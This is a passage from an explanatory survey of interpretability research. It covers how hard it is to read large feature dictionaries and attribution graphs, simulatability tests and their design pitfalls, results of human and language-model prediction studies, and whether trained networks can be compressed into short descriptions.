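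Doubling the size of a feature dictionary doubles the time it takes to read if each feature makes sense by itself, but if any two features might affect each other, it also roughly quadruples the number of pairs to consider. Thirty million features form about 450 trillion pairs, and considering each pair for one second would take more than 60 million person-years.

The reply works only if two conditions hold. The first is that features, or groups of features, interact with few others. Cowan defines a chunk in memory as a set of concepts with strong associations to one another and much weaker ones to the other chunks in use. Similarly, a reader can treat a group of features as one thing only if those features interact mostly with one another. The second condition is that the boundary around a group is reliable, so that someone who knows the group's label doesn't have to look inside. If a sorting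 function also deletes a file, programmers who trust its name won't know about the deletion.

The addition diagram comes close to meeting both conditions. Suppressing either the last-digit path or the size estimate leaves the other mostly intact, so a reader can learn the two paths separately. Combining them means joining a rough size with a last digit, which anyone can keep in mind.

In other cases, inputs matter only in combination. Suppose a feature activates only when its total input exceeds 5, and two earlier features contribute 3 each. Someone who studies either one alone will correctly conclude that it can't activate the later feature, but will miss that the two together do. This is easy to spot with two inputs, but a typical node in a pruned graph may have around a hundred, and a reader can consider perhaps four at once.

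It would help if people could learn how a feature affects the others once, instead of finding out again on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried this by examining the connections between features in the replacement model without reference to any prompt. These connections were often harder to interpret than an attribution graph because of *weight interference*: features share the same limited space, so the weights also connect unrelated features. The approach worked for the addition of small numbers. Elsewhere, a reader usually needs a particular prompt to tell which connections matter, and what they learn may not hold for the next prompt.

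The boundaries of a network's parts are often unreliable as well. A feature labelled "US cities" may leave out the two largest, and the features that keep Haiku from completing "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 9 are outside the part that adds. Software has similar bugs, but programmers still understand much of it because they wrote it in separate pieces, so that they wouldn't have to keep all of it in mind, and they can rewrite a piece that depends on too much else. Ordinary training doesn't push a network to divide its work into parts that suit a human reader.

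Researchers have to measure how far a reader can study the parts of a network separately, for each network and each task. They could suppress two groups of features separately and then both together. If suppressing one group lowers the answer's score by 2 and suppressing the other lowers it by 3, suppressing both should lower it by about 5 if the groups work independently. If the score falls by 9 instead, the groups interact, and a reader has to study them together.

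## Predicting the model as a test of understanding

A reader who studies a network a few features at a time can still misunderstand it. Feeling that she followed the explanation is poor evidence that she understands the network. Researchers have proposed testing understanding by giving people an explanation and asking them to predict what the model will do. If people predict better with the explanation than without it, it has conveyed some understanding of the model. Chiaburu and colleagues and Boggust and colleagues tested people on single features in a similar way, but in this test people predict the output of the whole model.

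### From running a model to predicting it

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers called models interpretable without saying what they meant. One meaning he identified was *simulatability*, which requires that a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Whether a person can do this depends mostly on the model's size. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes–no questions, can have over a million endings after 20 levels. Lipton therefore thought a very deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

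A person can carry out a calculation correctly without learning anything from it. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed testing what people can do with an explanation, because researchers had mostly assumed they would recognize an interpretable model when they saw one. Two of the tasks it proposed became standard.

In *forward simulation*, people get an explanation and a new input, and predict the model's output. For example, they might predict whether a bank's model will approve a new applicant. In *counterfactual simulation*, they also see what the model did with one input, and reason about a changed version of it. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, people say what would have to change for the model to give a different output, such as approving an applicant it had refused. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) has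 the researchers make the change and people predict the result, because this is easier to run on a large scale. The researchers might raise the refused applicant's income by $10,000 and ask whether the model would still refuse. Later studies mostly follow this version.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that the model also answers "yes" for penguins. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

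### The measure

The usual measure is a difference between two probabilities:

$$\text{gain} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

A prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong. If people correctly predict 72% of the outputs with the explanation and 60% without it, the gain is 12 percentage points. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) both use this comparison. In both, the simulator (the person or language model making the predictions) first sees the original question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, then sees all three again with an explanation.

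A negative gain means the explanation misled people. A gain near zero is harder to interpret, because the explanation may be useless or people may have predicted nearly everything without it. An engineer who built the model might score 95% before reading the explanation and 95% afterwards. She understands the model well, but not because of the explanation. Researchers should report accuracy as well as gain, because the gain measures only what the explanation added, not how well the person can predict the model.

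Chen and colleagues consider only the questions to which an explanation implies an answer, and measure how often that answer matches the model's. They call this *precision*. A narrow explanation can have perfect precision but add little. Suppose someone learns only that a model calls every film review containing "masterpiece" positive, and the word appears in 5 of 1,000 reviews. If she could otherwise only guess, the explanation would give her about 2.5 more correct predictions per 1,000 reviews. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure *generality*, which is how varied the questions covered by an explanation are. Hase and Bansal instead have people predict every output, so an explanation that rarely applies gets little credit.

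### Designing the test

Suppose a model sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and researchers want to know whether explaining some of its decisions helps people understand it. They have to test people on different reviews from the ones they explain, because many explanations reveal the model's decision. LIME, a common method for estimating how much each word contributed to a decision, also shows the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that used the same items for explanation and testing. An attribution graph would have the same problem because it includes the output, so someone looking at the Dallas graph can say "Austin" without following any of its paths.

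The researchers also need a control group that gets no explanations. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs on 16 or 32 new ones. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs on the same new ones again. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but participants had also studied the examples and tried the questions twice. A control group that went through both rounds without explanations would show how much the repetition helps. If the group with explanations improves from 60% to 72% and the control group from 60% to 66%, the explanations account for only 6 of the 12 points.

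The choice of test reviews can matter even more. Suppose the model is right about 90% of ordinary reviews. Someone who knows nothing about the model but judges every review correctly will predict 90% of its outputs. On a sample where the model is right half the time, the same person will predict 50%.

Now suppose that, according to the explanation, the model ignores the word "not", and that this causes 60% of its mistakes. A reader who learns this can predict those mistakes. She also wrongly expects a mistake on 2% of the reviews that the model gets right, because other words in them make up for the missing "not". Her results on the two samples look very different:

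| | 1,000 ordinary reviews | 100 balanced reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Model right / wrong | 900 / 100 | 50 / 50 |
| Correct predictions without the explanation | 900 (90%) | 50 (50%) |
| Correct predictions with the explanation | 882 + 60 = 942 (94.2%) | 49 + 30 = 79 (79%) |
| Gain | 4.2 points | 29 points |

She has learned the same thing in both cases, but a small study could easily miss a gain of 4.2 points. Even with more than 2,000 responses, the margins of error in Hase and Bansal's study were mostly between 8 and 13 points. The balanced sample makes the gain easier to detect, but it understates how well she would predict the model in ordinary use.

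Hase and Bansal used samples with equal numbers of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. Otherwise, if a model called 70% of the test reviews positive, a person could score 70% by always saying "positive". In the counterfactual test, half of the changes left the model's output the same. This matters because, according to Hong and Roth, simulators tend to repeat the model's original answer.

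Even with a balanced sample, researchers need the control group, because people and models often make the same mistakes. If sarcasm misleads both, a person can predict the model's error by making the same one. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models as simulators, which scored above 0.7 on several balanced datasets without seeing explanations or examples. A simulator that always gave the right answer would score only 0.5, so these simulators must have matched at least 40% of the model's errors (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7).

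Some researchers try to prevent simulators from solving the task themselves by renaming the classes "Class 1" and "Class 2". But then an explanation can help just by revealing which class is which. For example, if a model sorts biographies by profession, the simulator may learn from the word "surgeon" in an explanation what Class 1 is, but not how the model recognises surgeons. Poché and colleagues recommend also testing a dummy explanation that only names the class. If an explanation does no better than the dummy, the simulator has probably learned nothing about the model from it.

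Researchers also have to decide whether people can look at the explanations while they predict. Participants in Hase and Bansal's forward test couldn't, and some said it was hard to remember what they had learned. Withholding the explanations shows what people have learned. But a researcher who can answer new questions by looking at a graph also understands something, even if she can't remember the graph. With large graphs, it would be worth testing people both with and without the graph, always on prompts other than the one it describes.

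Researchers should report results for experts and lay readers separately. If experts gain 20 points and lay readers gain nothing, the average for equal groups is 10 points, which describes neither group. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that lay participants are cheaper and easier to find, but that people's expertise affects what they can take in. Hase and Bansal recruited undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, because their explanations involved conditional probabilities. Expertise in the subject matter also differs from expertise in interpretability. A film critic may judge film reviews better than an interpretability researcher but be unable to read an attribution graph.

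### Whether prediction is enough

An editor who has used the review model every day for a year may know that it tends to make mistakes on reviews containing "not" and usually rates long reviews as negative. She can predict its outputs well without knowing how it works internally. Her skill doesn't undermine the gain as a measure of what an explanation adds, because she would score just as well without one. But an explanation can produce a gain by teaching other people the patterns she has noticed. Telling them that the model usually rates long reviews as negative might produce a large gain without describing the mechanism.

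People can also predict a model's behavior from a clue inside it that they misunderstand. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small language-model-style networks to classify strings of brackets as true or false. Each training string satisfied both of two rules or neither, so a network could classify them all correctly with either rule. The *counting* rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The *nesting* rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones, reading from the left. To find out which rule a network had learned, the researchers tested it on strings such as "())(", which satisfies only the counting rule.

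They then tried to predict the rule from each network's activity on ordinary strings. In some networks, certain attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) distinguished the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. These networks usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. One might conclude that the heads carried out the rule.

For many of the heads, that conclusion is wrong. Li and colleagues erased the attention patterns by making every head attend evenly to all earlier positions. Networks whose heads always favoured the offending positions then followed the nesting rule less often, as expected. But networks with a different and more common kind of head followed it more often. The pattern in those heads was a good sign that a network used the nesting rule, but it also made the network follow the rule less often.

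Li and colleagues are satisfied with this result because they care about prediction, whether or not the clue is part of the mechanism. They compare it to genetics, where researchers can link red hair to painkiller tolerance without first working out the cause. This is reasonable if the aim is to know which networks to trust with strange inputs. But someone who knows only the correlation can predict which rule a network follows without understanding how the network follows it. She can't tell when the correlation will stop holding, and she would predict the opposite of what happens when the heads are removed.

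### Whether prediction is necessary

People can also understand a mechanism without being able to predict its outputs. Someone who understands the kinetic theory of gases can't predict where a particular molecule will be in a minute. The LessWrong post *one way to think about ml transparency* gives the example of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to choose a move by trying out many possible continuations. A programmer can know every step of the method and still not know which move the program will choose in a difficult position. If understanding the program required reproducing its moves in her head, she would need to play as well as it does.

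The post therefore distinguishes reproducing an algorithm's decisions from operating the algorithm with a pen, blank paper and unlimited time after a few hours of study. By this standard a person can understand tree search but not a large network, because nobody could memorise the weights. Commenters pointed out that nobody could memorise a large decision tree either. One suggested that a person could instead learn how to train the network and rebuild it from the training data. The post's author replied that this would make the training process transparent, but not the resulting model. Lillicrap and Kording had the same problem with their image recogniser.

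The example supports a more general objection to prediction tests. If a model can prove theorems that no mathematician can, a reader would have to find the proofs to predict them in full, and no explanation will help the reader do that in an afternoon. The objection applies to outputs that are hard to produce, but a commenter on the post noted an exception. A model might learn a very simple rule that nobody had thought of, and people could then predict the model by following the rule, even though it had been better than them at the task.

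Even without such a rule, people may be able to predict what kind of thing a more capable model will do. A programmer who understands tree search can expect a program that uses it to play worse with less time, and to miss a trap that depends on one unlikely reply. A person who understands why Haiku invents facts might predict which names will lead it to do so, but not the facts it will invent. She might also predict what happens when a researcher suppresses a group of features.

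This seems a good reply, but broad predictions are often easy for everyone. For example, anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner. Researchers therefore still need a control group, and they should decide beforehand how specific a prediction has to be. When a task is beyond the reader, her failure to predict each answer is weak evidence that she doesn't understand the model. But if she also can't predict the kind of answer or the effect of any change, it is hard to see what she understands.

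### Interventions and unfamiliar inputs

Researchers can make the test harder for people who know only a model's habits by asking what will happen when someone changes the model's internal activity. A year of using the review model gives the editor no basis for predicting what suppressing a feature will do. Someone who understood the addition diagram could have predicted which path each suppression would disrupt.

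But a person can correctly predict the effects of interventions on ordinary inputs and still be wrong about unfamiliar ones. When Li and colleagues erased the attention patterns, accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but behaviour on unfamiliar strings often changed greatly. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.24. They suspect that the networks have backup mechanisms that compensate on ordinary strings but fail on unfamiliar ones. If so, a researcher who suppresses a mechanism and sees no effect has only weak evidence that it doesn't matter.

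Unfamiliar inputs also expose behavior that a person would not expect even after watching a network classify thousands of ordinary ones. A few of the networks classified the new strings by their first bracket alone. They couldn't have been using that shortcut on ordinary strings, because they classified at least 99% of those correctly.

Unusual inputs can help distinguish between two explanations that fit everything seen so far. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses a translation model in which a mechanism might respond to a person's gender directly or use the person's profession as a proxy for it. Repeating the original experiment supports both explanations. But they lead to different predictions on an unusual sentence, such as one about a male nurse in a model that associates nursing with women. Anyone who wants to correct the model has to know which explanation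 is right.

Li and colleagues tested whether researchers could use a small network's internal activity to predict the rule it followed, but not every answer it gave. They did not compare readers of an explanation with a control group. They could also look for correlations across hundreds of networks. Nobody can train hundreds of copies of a large language model to do this, so a reader would have to reason from an explanation of a single model.

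The Dallas graph shows how researchers could combine these ideas. They could put a sentence before the original prompt saying that Dallas is now in Florida, then ask people to predict the model's answer. Someone who had read only the path through Texas would confidently predict "Tallahassee". Someone who also knew about the direct paths from Dallas would expect "Austin" to remain a strong competitor, though she couldn't tell from the graph which would win. The prompt "The state containing Miami has its capital in" wouldn't test understanding of the graph. Its readers and the control group would both predict "Tallahassee", because they know the answer and expect the model to know it too, so the gain would be zero however well the readers had understood the graph.

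## What the prediction experiments found

Researchers have run prediction tests on image classifiers, small text classifiers and a few language models. In most tests, explanations improved people's predictions little or not at all. The main exceptions were cases where the explanation pointed to a rule that a person could state in a sentence.

### Film reviews and incomes

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from 32 undergraduates, ten of whom took the test twice. One neural network sorted sentences from film reviews into positive and negative, and another judged from a person's record whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Without explanations, participants correctly predicted 63% of the first network's outputs and 71% of the second's. Each participant then saw one of five kinds of explanation. The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points their accuracy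 changed by:

| Method | What participants saw | Film reviews | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | How much the most important words or facts counted for or against the output | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | A rule that makes the same output very likely whenever it applies | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | The most similar known example | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | Small changes that would eventually reverse the output | −1.9 | +5.3 |
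| Composite | A combination of all four | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's effect on the income task is clearly different from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 20 points. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same predictions by type of test, prototypes raised accuracy by 9.5 points in the counterfactual test but not in the forward test. These are two successes in twenty comparisons, and about one would pass the usual 5% threshold even if no explanation worked, so the evidence for either effect is fairly weak.

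One test question suggests why explanations sometimes help. The network classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and participants had to predict its output after "sucks" was replaced with "bothers". LIME showed that "funny" and "moment" outweighed "sucks", so a participant could infer that the output would stay the same. Among people who saw LIME or prototype explanations, the number of correct answers rose from three out of six to five out of six.

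In the other case, the network classified a review of "a bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. The edited review had "teary" instead. Anchor's rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so even if the rule was accurate, it didn't help readers predict the network's answer for this one. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers were correct.

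Participants also rated how well each explanation showed why the network had produced its output, but their ratings did not predict whether they answered correctly. For film reviews, a rating one point higher on the seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Participants rated the composite explanations among the best, although these had no clear effect on their predictions.

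### Wolves, leaves and foxes

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger study with 1,150 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short tasks. They criticised Hase and Bansal's design for allowing practice effects, so each person in their study saw only one kind of explanation or none.

In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the model's answers, then predicted its answers on seven new pictures. The explanations were heatmaps, which mark the parts of a picture that most influenced the model's answer. Participants saw heatmaps only for the pictures they studied, but they could look back at these while predicting.

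Each task had eight groups of about 30 people. Six groups saw heatmaps made by different methods, and one saw none. The eighth saw heatmaps that marked eye-catching parts of the picture without using the model. If this group had improved too, the improvement in the other groups might have come only from paying more attention.

The first model distinguished wolves from huskies, but it had learned to do so mainly from the background, such as snow or grass. The second sorted leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the wolves and the foxes, the model was wrong on half of the pictures, so knowing the animals didn't help. The table gives each group's accuracy, averaged over the three rounds:

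| Task | No heatmap | Heatmap unrelated to the model | Best of the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves and huskies | 62% | 59% | 82% |
| Leaves | 75% | 77% | 85% |
| Foxes | 60% | 56% | 60% |

The gain of about 20 points for wolves and huskies shows that an explanation can greatly help people predict what a model will do. Picking the best of six methods exaggerates the gain, but on each of the first two tasks, three of the six were significantly better than no heatmap. Only SmoothGrad was among the three on both tasks. The simplest method was one of the worst for wolves but the best for leaves.

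None of the methods helped people predict the model's answers on the fox task. Colin and colleagues found that the fox heatmaps were no less faithful than those for the other two tasks, based on a common measure of how far the model's score falls when the most important pixels are removed. On the other two tasks, some of the most faithful methods by this measure were among the least useful to people. The fox heatmaps weren't more complicated either.

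Colin and colleagues think the problem is that a heatmap shows which parts of an image the model uses but not which features of those parts. If a heatmap marks a fox's ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether the model is responding to their length, shape or colour. With the wolves, knowing that the model used the snow was enough. The researchers also found that heatmaps helped less when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike, which supports their explanation. It is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

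### Teaching grandmasters from AlphaZero

Heatmaps show which parts of an input matter, but not what happens inside the network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) took chess concepts from the internal activity of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself, and taught them to people. They looked for directions in that activity that corresponded to concepts, much like features. They kept the ones that seemed new compared with human games and that they could teach to a weaker network.

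Four leading grandmasters first chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions. Finally, they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

The final positions were new, so the grandmasters could not have improved just by memorising answers. But each grandmaster was compared only with their own earlier score. No comparable group studied AlphaZero's moves in positions chosen without the concepts, so the improvement may have come partly from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The sample was also very small. If each of the four grandmasters had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved one time in sixteen.

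The AlphaZero study is still the clearest case of experts learning something from a network's internals. On Strevens's account, the grandmasters may have grasped the concepts, since they seem to have recognised them in new positions. But they learned more about chess than about AlphaZero. The researchers used the network's activity to choose which positions to show, and the grandmasters learned from the positions and moves. They could not predict from these what AlphaZero would do if someone suppressed one of the directions in its activity.

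### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can explain its own answers in plain words. Chen and colleagues tested such explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models. They found that the explanations often led readers to expect answers the model didn't give, and that how convincing an explanation seemed had little to do with how well it predicted the model's answers. They didn't test people without explanations, so the study can't show how much the explanations improved people's predictions.

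Hong and Roth added that comparison in a later study, reported in January 2026, which tested GPT-4's explanations with 28 student volunteers, from bachelor's to doctoral level. Most used language models often, but only two knew the research on explaining AI well. The volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to altered versions of yes–no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. In one example, GPT-4 had said that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. The altered question asked whether they could if someone modified them to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins.

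The volunteers' accuracy rose only slightly, from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose sharply, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. This pattern resembles the illusion of understanding that Rozenblit and Keil found with everyday devices.

The study included 700 predictions with explanations and 700 without, so a difference of 2 percentage points is about 14 more correct answers. Two unrelated samples of that size would often differ by that much by chance. Comparing the same people on the same questions is more sensitive, but it brings back the practice problem that Colin and colleagues criticised.

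The results also depended on how the researchers had changed the questions:

| Change to the question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Makes a word such as "all" or "some" stronger or weaker | 82% | 84% |
| Reverses an assumption, as with the modified Oscars | 36% | 40% |
| Written freely by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
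| Written freely by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written freely by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |

People did worse than a coin toss on two of the seven kinds of question, both with and without explanations. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations consistently help both people and language models to predict GPT-4, but that seems to overstate the benefit to people.

The volunteers' written reasons help explain these results. Volunteers did best when an explanation stated a criterion that also settled the changed question. Explanations often didn't mention the condition the researchers had changed, so volunteers had to guess. Sometimes a convincing detail led them to abandon a correct prediction. One volunteer reasoned that the explanation "already compares mail carriers to more dangerous jobs", so GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous.

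GPT-4's explanations also may not describe how it produced its answers, and Hong and Roth don't claim they do. Even a larger gain in prediction might have come only from learning the model's habits.

### Language models in place of people

Human studies are slow and expensive, and their results are often too imprecise to distinguish a small gain from none. Halving a margin of error takes about four times as many predictions. Researchers have therefore started to use language models as simulators. A model can make thousands of predictions cheaply, and the test is easy to repeat with other explanations.

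Hong and Roth gave the test to two language models as well as to people. Explanations raised the score of the weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by about 30 percentage points and that of the stronger model, GPT-4.1, by about 15. These gains aren't directly comparable to the 2-point gain for people, who had to answer every question, because the models could say that they couldn't guess, which counted as a wrong answer.

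Much of the models' gain came from attempting more questions. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted 57% without explanations and 91% with them. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 84% to 88%. Its overall score, the product of the two figures, rose from 48% to 81%. If its accuracy had stayed at 84%, the score would have reached 77%, so about 29 of the 33 points gained came from attempting more questions.

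This may be a real gain, because the model answered many more questions without becoming less accurate. But it might have got many of those questions right the first time if the researchers had forced it to guess. The simplest solution is to make language models answer every question, as people have to.

The models were also poor substitutes for these participants. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with their yes–no predictions about 60% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 57% of the time, while coin tosses would agree 50% of the time. Simulators could still be useful if they ranked explanations in the same order as people do. Hong and Roth's study can't show whether they do, because the participants saw explanations only from GPT-4.

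### Simulators that ignore the explanation

Language models also know a lot about the tasks in these tests. In September 2026, Poché and colleagues showed how much this matters by repeating and extending *ConSim*, an earlier automated test. The simulator sees 20 texts with a classifier's answers, then predicts the classifier's answers on 20 more. The classifier is wrong on half of the 40 texts. In some versions, the simulator also gets explanations based on *concepts*, which are much like labelled features. Several methods, including sparse autoencoders, can find these concepts, so this is a test of small dictionaries.

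Poché and colleagues used six sets of texts, including film reviews, news stories and short biographies that the classifier sorts by profession. They added two other kinds of explanation, highlighted words and written justifications, and used four language models as simulators.

Simulators given only the task description and class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions. Concepts and highlighted words gave the main simulator, Qwen-3.5-9B, statistically significant gains, but these were small compared with the variation between settings. Two of the other simulators showed similar small gains, while Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern.

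Simulators barely distinguished good explanations from bad ones. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, the sparse autoencoder's concept for dentists included "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another method described a concept with "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" and listed it as evidence that a person was not a dentist. The two methods had the same average score, 0.712. On long film reviews from IMDB, the simulators almost always gave the correct answer, whatever the explanation, so they predicted the classifier poorly because it was wrong on half the reviews.

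Poché and colleagues suggest that the simulators were mostly doing the classification task themselves. Telling them to imitate another classifier even when they disagreed with it generally lowered their scores. The clearest gains came on a dataset of emotions, where classes such as anger and annoyance are hard to tell apart and a simulator's own judgement helps less. The explanations may also have contained little useful information. The experiment can't fully separate these two possibilities, so it doesn't show that the explanations would be useless to a reader who paid attention to them.

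*ConSim* tries to prevent this shortcut by hiding the names of the classes. In that version of the test, the dummy explanation that only names the class scored higher than every real method.

This also casts doubt on one of the more encouraging results for dictionaries. The sparse autoencoder ranked first among the real methods in the replication, and it had also done well in the original study. But most of the visible differences between methods appeared when the class names were hidden, and a concept described with "Dentistry" and "teeth" reveals the class name almost as clearly as the dummy does. The ranking alone can't show whether the autoencoder ranked highly because it described the classifier well or because its words revealed the names.

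These simulators had at most 15 billion weights and did not reason step by step before answering. Larger models might make better use of explanations. They would also be even better at the tasks, so researchers would still need the dummy and a test without explanations.

### Other ways to build a simulator

*ALMANACS* (2023) also uses a language model to make the predictions, but tests it on questions that differ systematically from the ones it has studied. This simulator can often predict answers to familiar questions by interpolating between answers it has already seen, so an explanation of how the model being explained reasons should help more on unfamiliar ones. The benchmark tested several kinds of explanation for language models' yes-or-no answers, and on average none did better than no explanation. Even on unfamiliar questions, an explanation can improve predictions without describing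 the model. If the model is usually right, a program that works out the correct answer and presents it as an explanation will improve the simulator's predictions.

Another approach is to train a new model for the purpose. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) gives an agent the information a person would see, including the explanation, and trains it to answer the question the person would face, such as what a model will output or whether the model has a particular fault. The agent's accuracy on new cases shows how useful the information is for that question.

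Such an agent doesn't start with a language model's knowledge of surgeons or film reviews, so it can't take the same shortcut. If a capable agent can't learn to predict the model from many explained examples, the explanations probably don't contain what a person would need. Success is weaker evidence that the explanations would help a person, because an agent can train on thousands of examples and use small numerical patterns that no person would notice. The participants in Colin and colleagues' study learned from fifteen pictures.

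A language model processes an explanation more like a person does than a trained agent does, but it already contains too much information about the task. Tests with a trained agent show what someone could in principle extract from the explanation, but not whether a person would manage it. Researchers can use both to discard bad explanations before paying people to test the rest.

### What nobody has tested

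No published experiment seems to have tested whether studying a dictionary or an attribution graph of a language model helps people predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. The human studies above tested explanations of image classifiers, of small networks that classify text or personal records, and of GPT-4's written answers. The AlphaZero study used a network's internal activity, but it was about chess and had no control group.

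Research on explaining language models still concentrates on other kinds of explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) covers highlighted text, written justifications and step-by-step reasoning. Participants in its human study judged whether a model's fact-checking verdicts were right, but did not have to predict what the model would say. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists evaluation among the field's open problems.

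Several experiments come close to testing whether people can use an explanation to predict what a whole model will do. Boggust and colleagues, and Chiaburu and colleagues, tested people only on single features. Kerrigan and colleagues gave PhD students a whole dictionary to explore but did not test their predictions. The original *ConSim* study explained Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, as well as smaller models. But it used Llama-3-8B as a classifier, and language models rather than people read the explanations.

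Without an experiment, we can't say whether dictionaries and graphs help people, but there is some reason to expect them to do better than heatmaps. If Colin and colleagues are right that heatmaps fail because they don't show what the model detects, an accurately labeled feature supplies the missing information. A graph also shows intermediate steps, such as the one through Texas, that highlighted words or a similar example wouldn't reveal.

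There are also reasons to doubt that attribution graphs would help people predict a network's behavior. The largest gain in these studies came from one simple rule about backgrounds, and few attribution graphs can be summarized that simply. Each graph also explains only one prompt, so its readers could face the same problem as the people who learned about "bittersweet" and then had to predict the network's output on a review without the word.

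A study of modest size could fill the gap. If people predict 60% of a model's outputs correctly without graphs, detecting a rise to 70% would take about 350 independent predictions from each of two groups, by a standard calculation. With 20 predictions per person, that is 18 people per group. Predictions from the same person aren't independent, so it would be safer to double the number to 36. If each person in one group spent ten hours studying graphs, the reading would take 360 hours, which is a lot for volunteers but little compared with the work that has gone into producing the graphs.

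## Whether a trained network has a short description

In the prediction experiments, explanations helped people most when they pointed to a rule that fits in one sentence, such as "the model relies on snow." Perhaps few networks follow rules that simple. Lillicrap and Kording argue that a capable network probably has no short description. If so, people may never understand how the trained network works, even though they can understand how it was trained.

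### The argument

Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People need a compact description of a system to understand it in any meaningful way.
2. A network that does a complicated task well has stored a great deal of information about a complicated world.
3. Most of that information can't be compressed.
4. People can therefore understand the training recipe, which is short, but perhaps not the trained network.

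Lillicrap and Kording illustrate compression with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. For Go, nobody knows a short list of rules that would make someone a strong player, although people have long tried to write one in instruction books. Lillicrap and Kording think that however many rules a short list included, the remaining ones would still improve a player's game a lot. They estimate that Go has about 10<sup>1600</sup> reasonably likely games, so knowledge that excluded half of them would still leave 5 × 10<sup>1599</sup>.

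Their example of knowledge about the world is what adults know about balloons. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that the ones in a famous song are red. Nobody could work out any of these facts from the others, so a complete description has to include each one.

The recipe, by contrast, fits on a few pages. It consists of the network's architecture, the penalty that training reduces, and the rule for adjusting the weights. Someone who knows the recipe can adapt it to build a network for a different task, which they couldn't do with only the weights.

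### How well the premises hold up

Lillicrap and Kording themselves qualify the first premise, saying only that compactness has been necessary "so far". London taxi drivers may be a counterexample. They memorise thousands of streets that no formula generates, and can immediately say how to get around a closed road. On Ylikoski's account, they understand the street network well without a compact description of it. But learning it takes them years, and a large language model has far more parts than London has streets.

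The evidence for the third premise comes from attempts to shrink networks. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters (weights and similar numbers). At eight bits each, that is 800,000 bits, which a person could read in five to eight hours at the speeds Zheng and Meister give for reading English. The length alone would therefore be no great obstacle. But the compressed network is still a list of numbers with no meaning to a reader, as Lillicrap and Kording also stress. And the failure of the methods available in 2019 doesn't prove that no shorter description exists. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that researchers might look for such a proof.

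Games are also a poor example of incompressible knowledge. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so its knowledge came from the rules of chess and the training program. Someone with that program, the same random numbers and enough computing power could in principle reproduce all its weights. By the standards of information theory, the trained network has a very short description. But a person needs a short description they can also reason with, and this one doesn't explain why AlphaZero chooses one move over another, because getting from the training program to the move takes an enormous calculation.

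Knowing what a network was trained to do doesn't guarantee a description of the network. The researcher Stephen Casper challenged people to examine a small transformer (the type of network used in language models) and recover the function that had produced its training labels. *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* reports that the solvers worked out how the network assigned labels. They argued that the network had never learned the original function, so looking for it there was hopeless.

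### Gases and phone books

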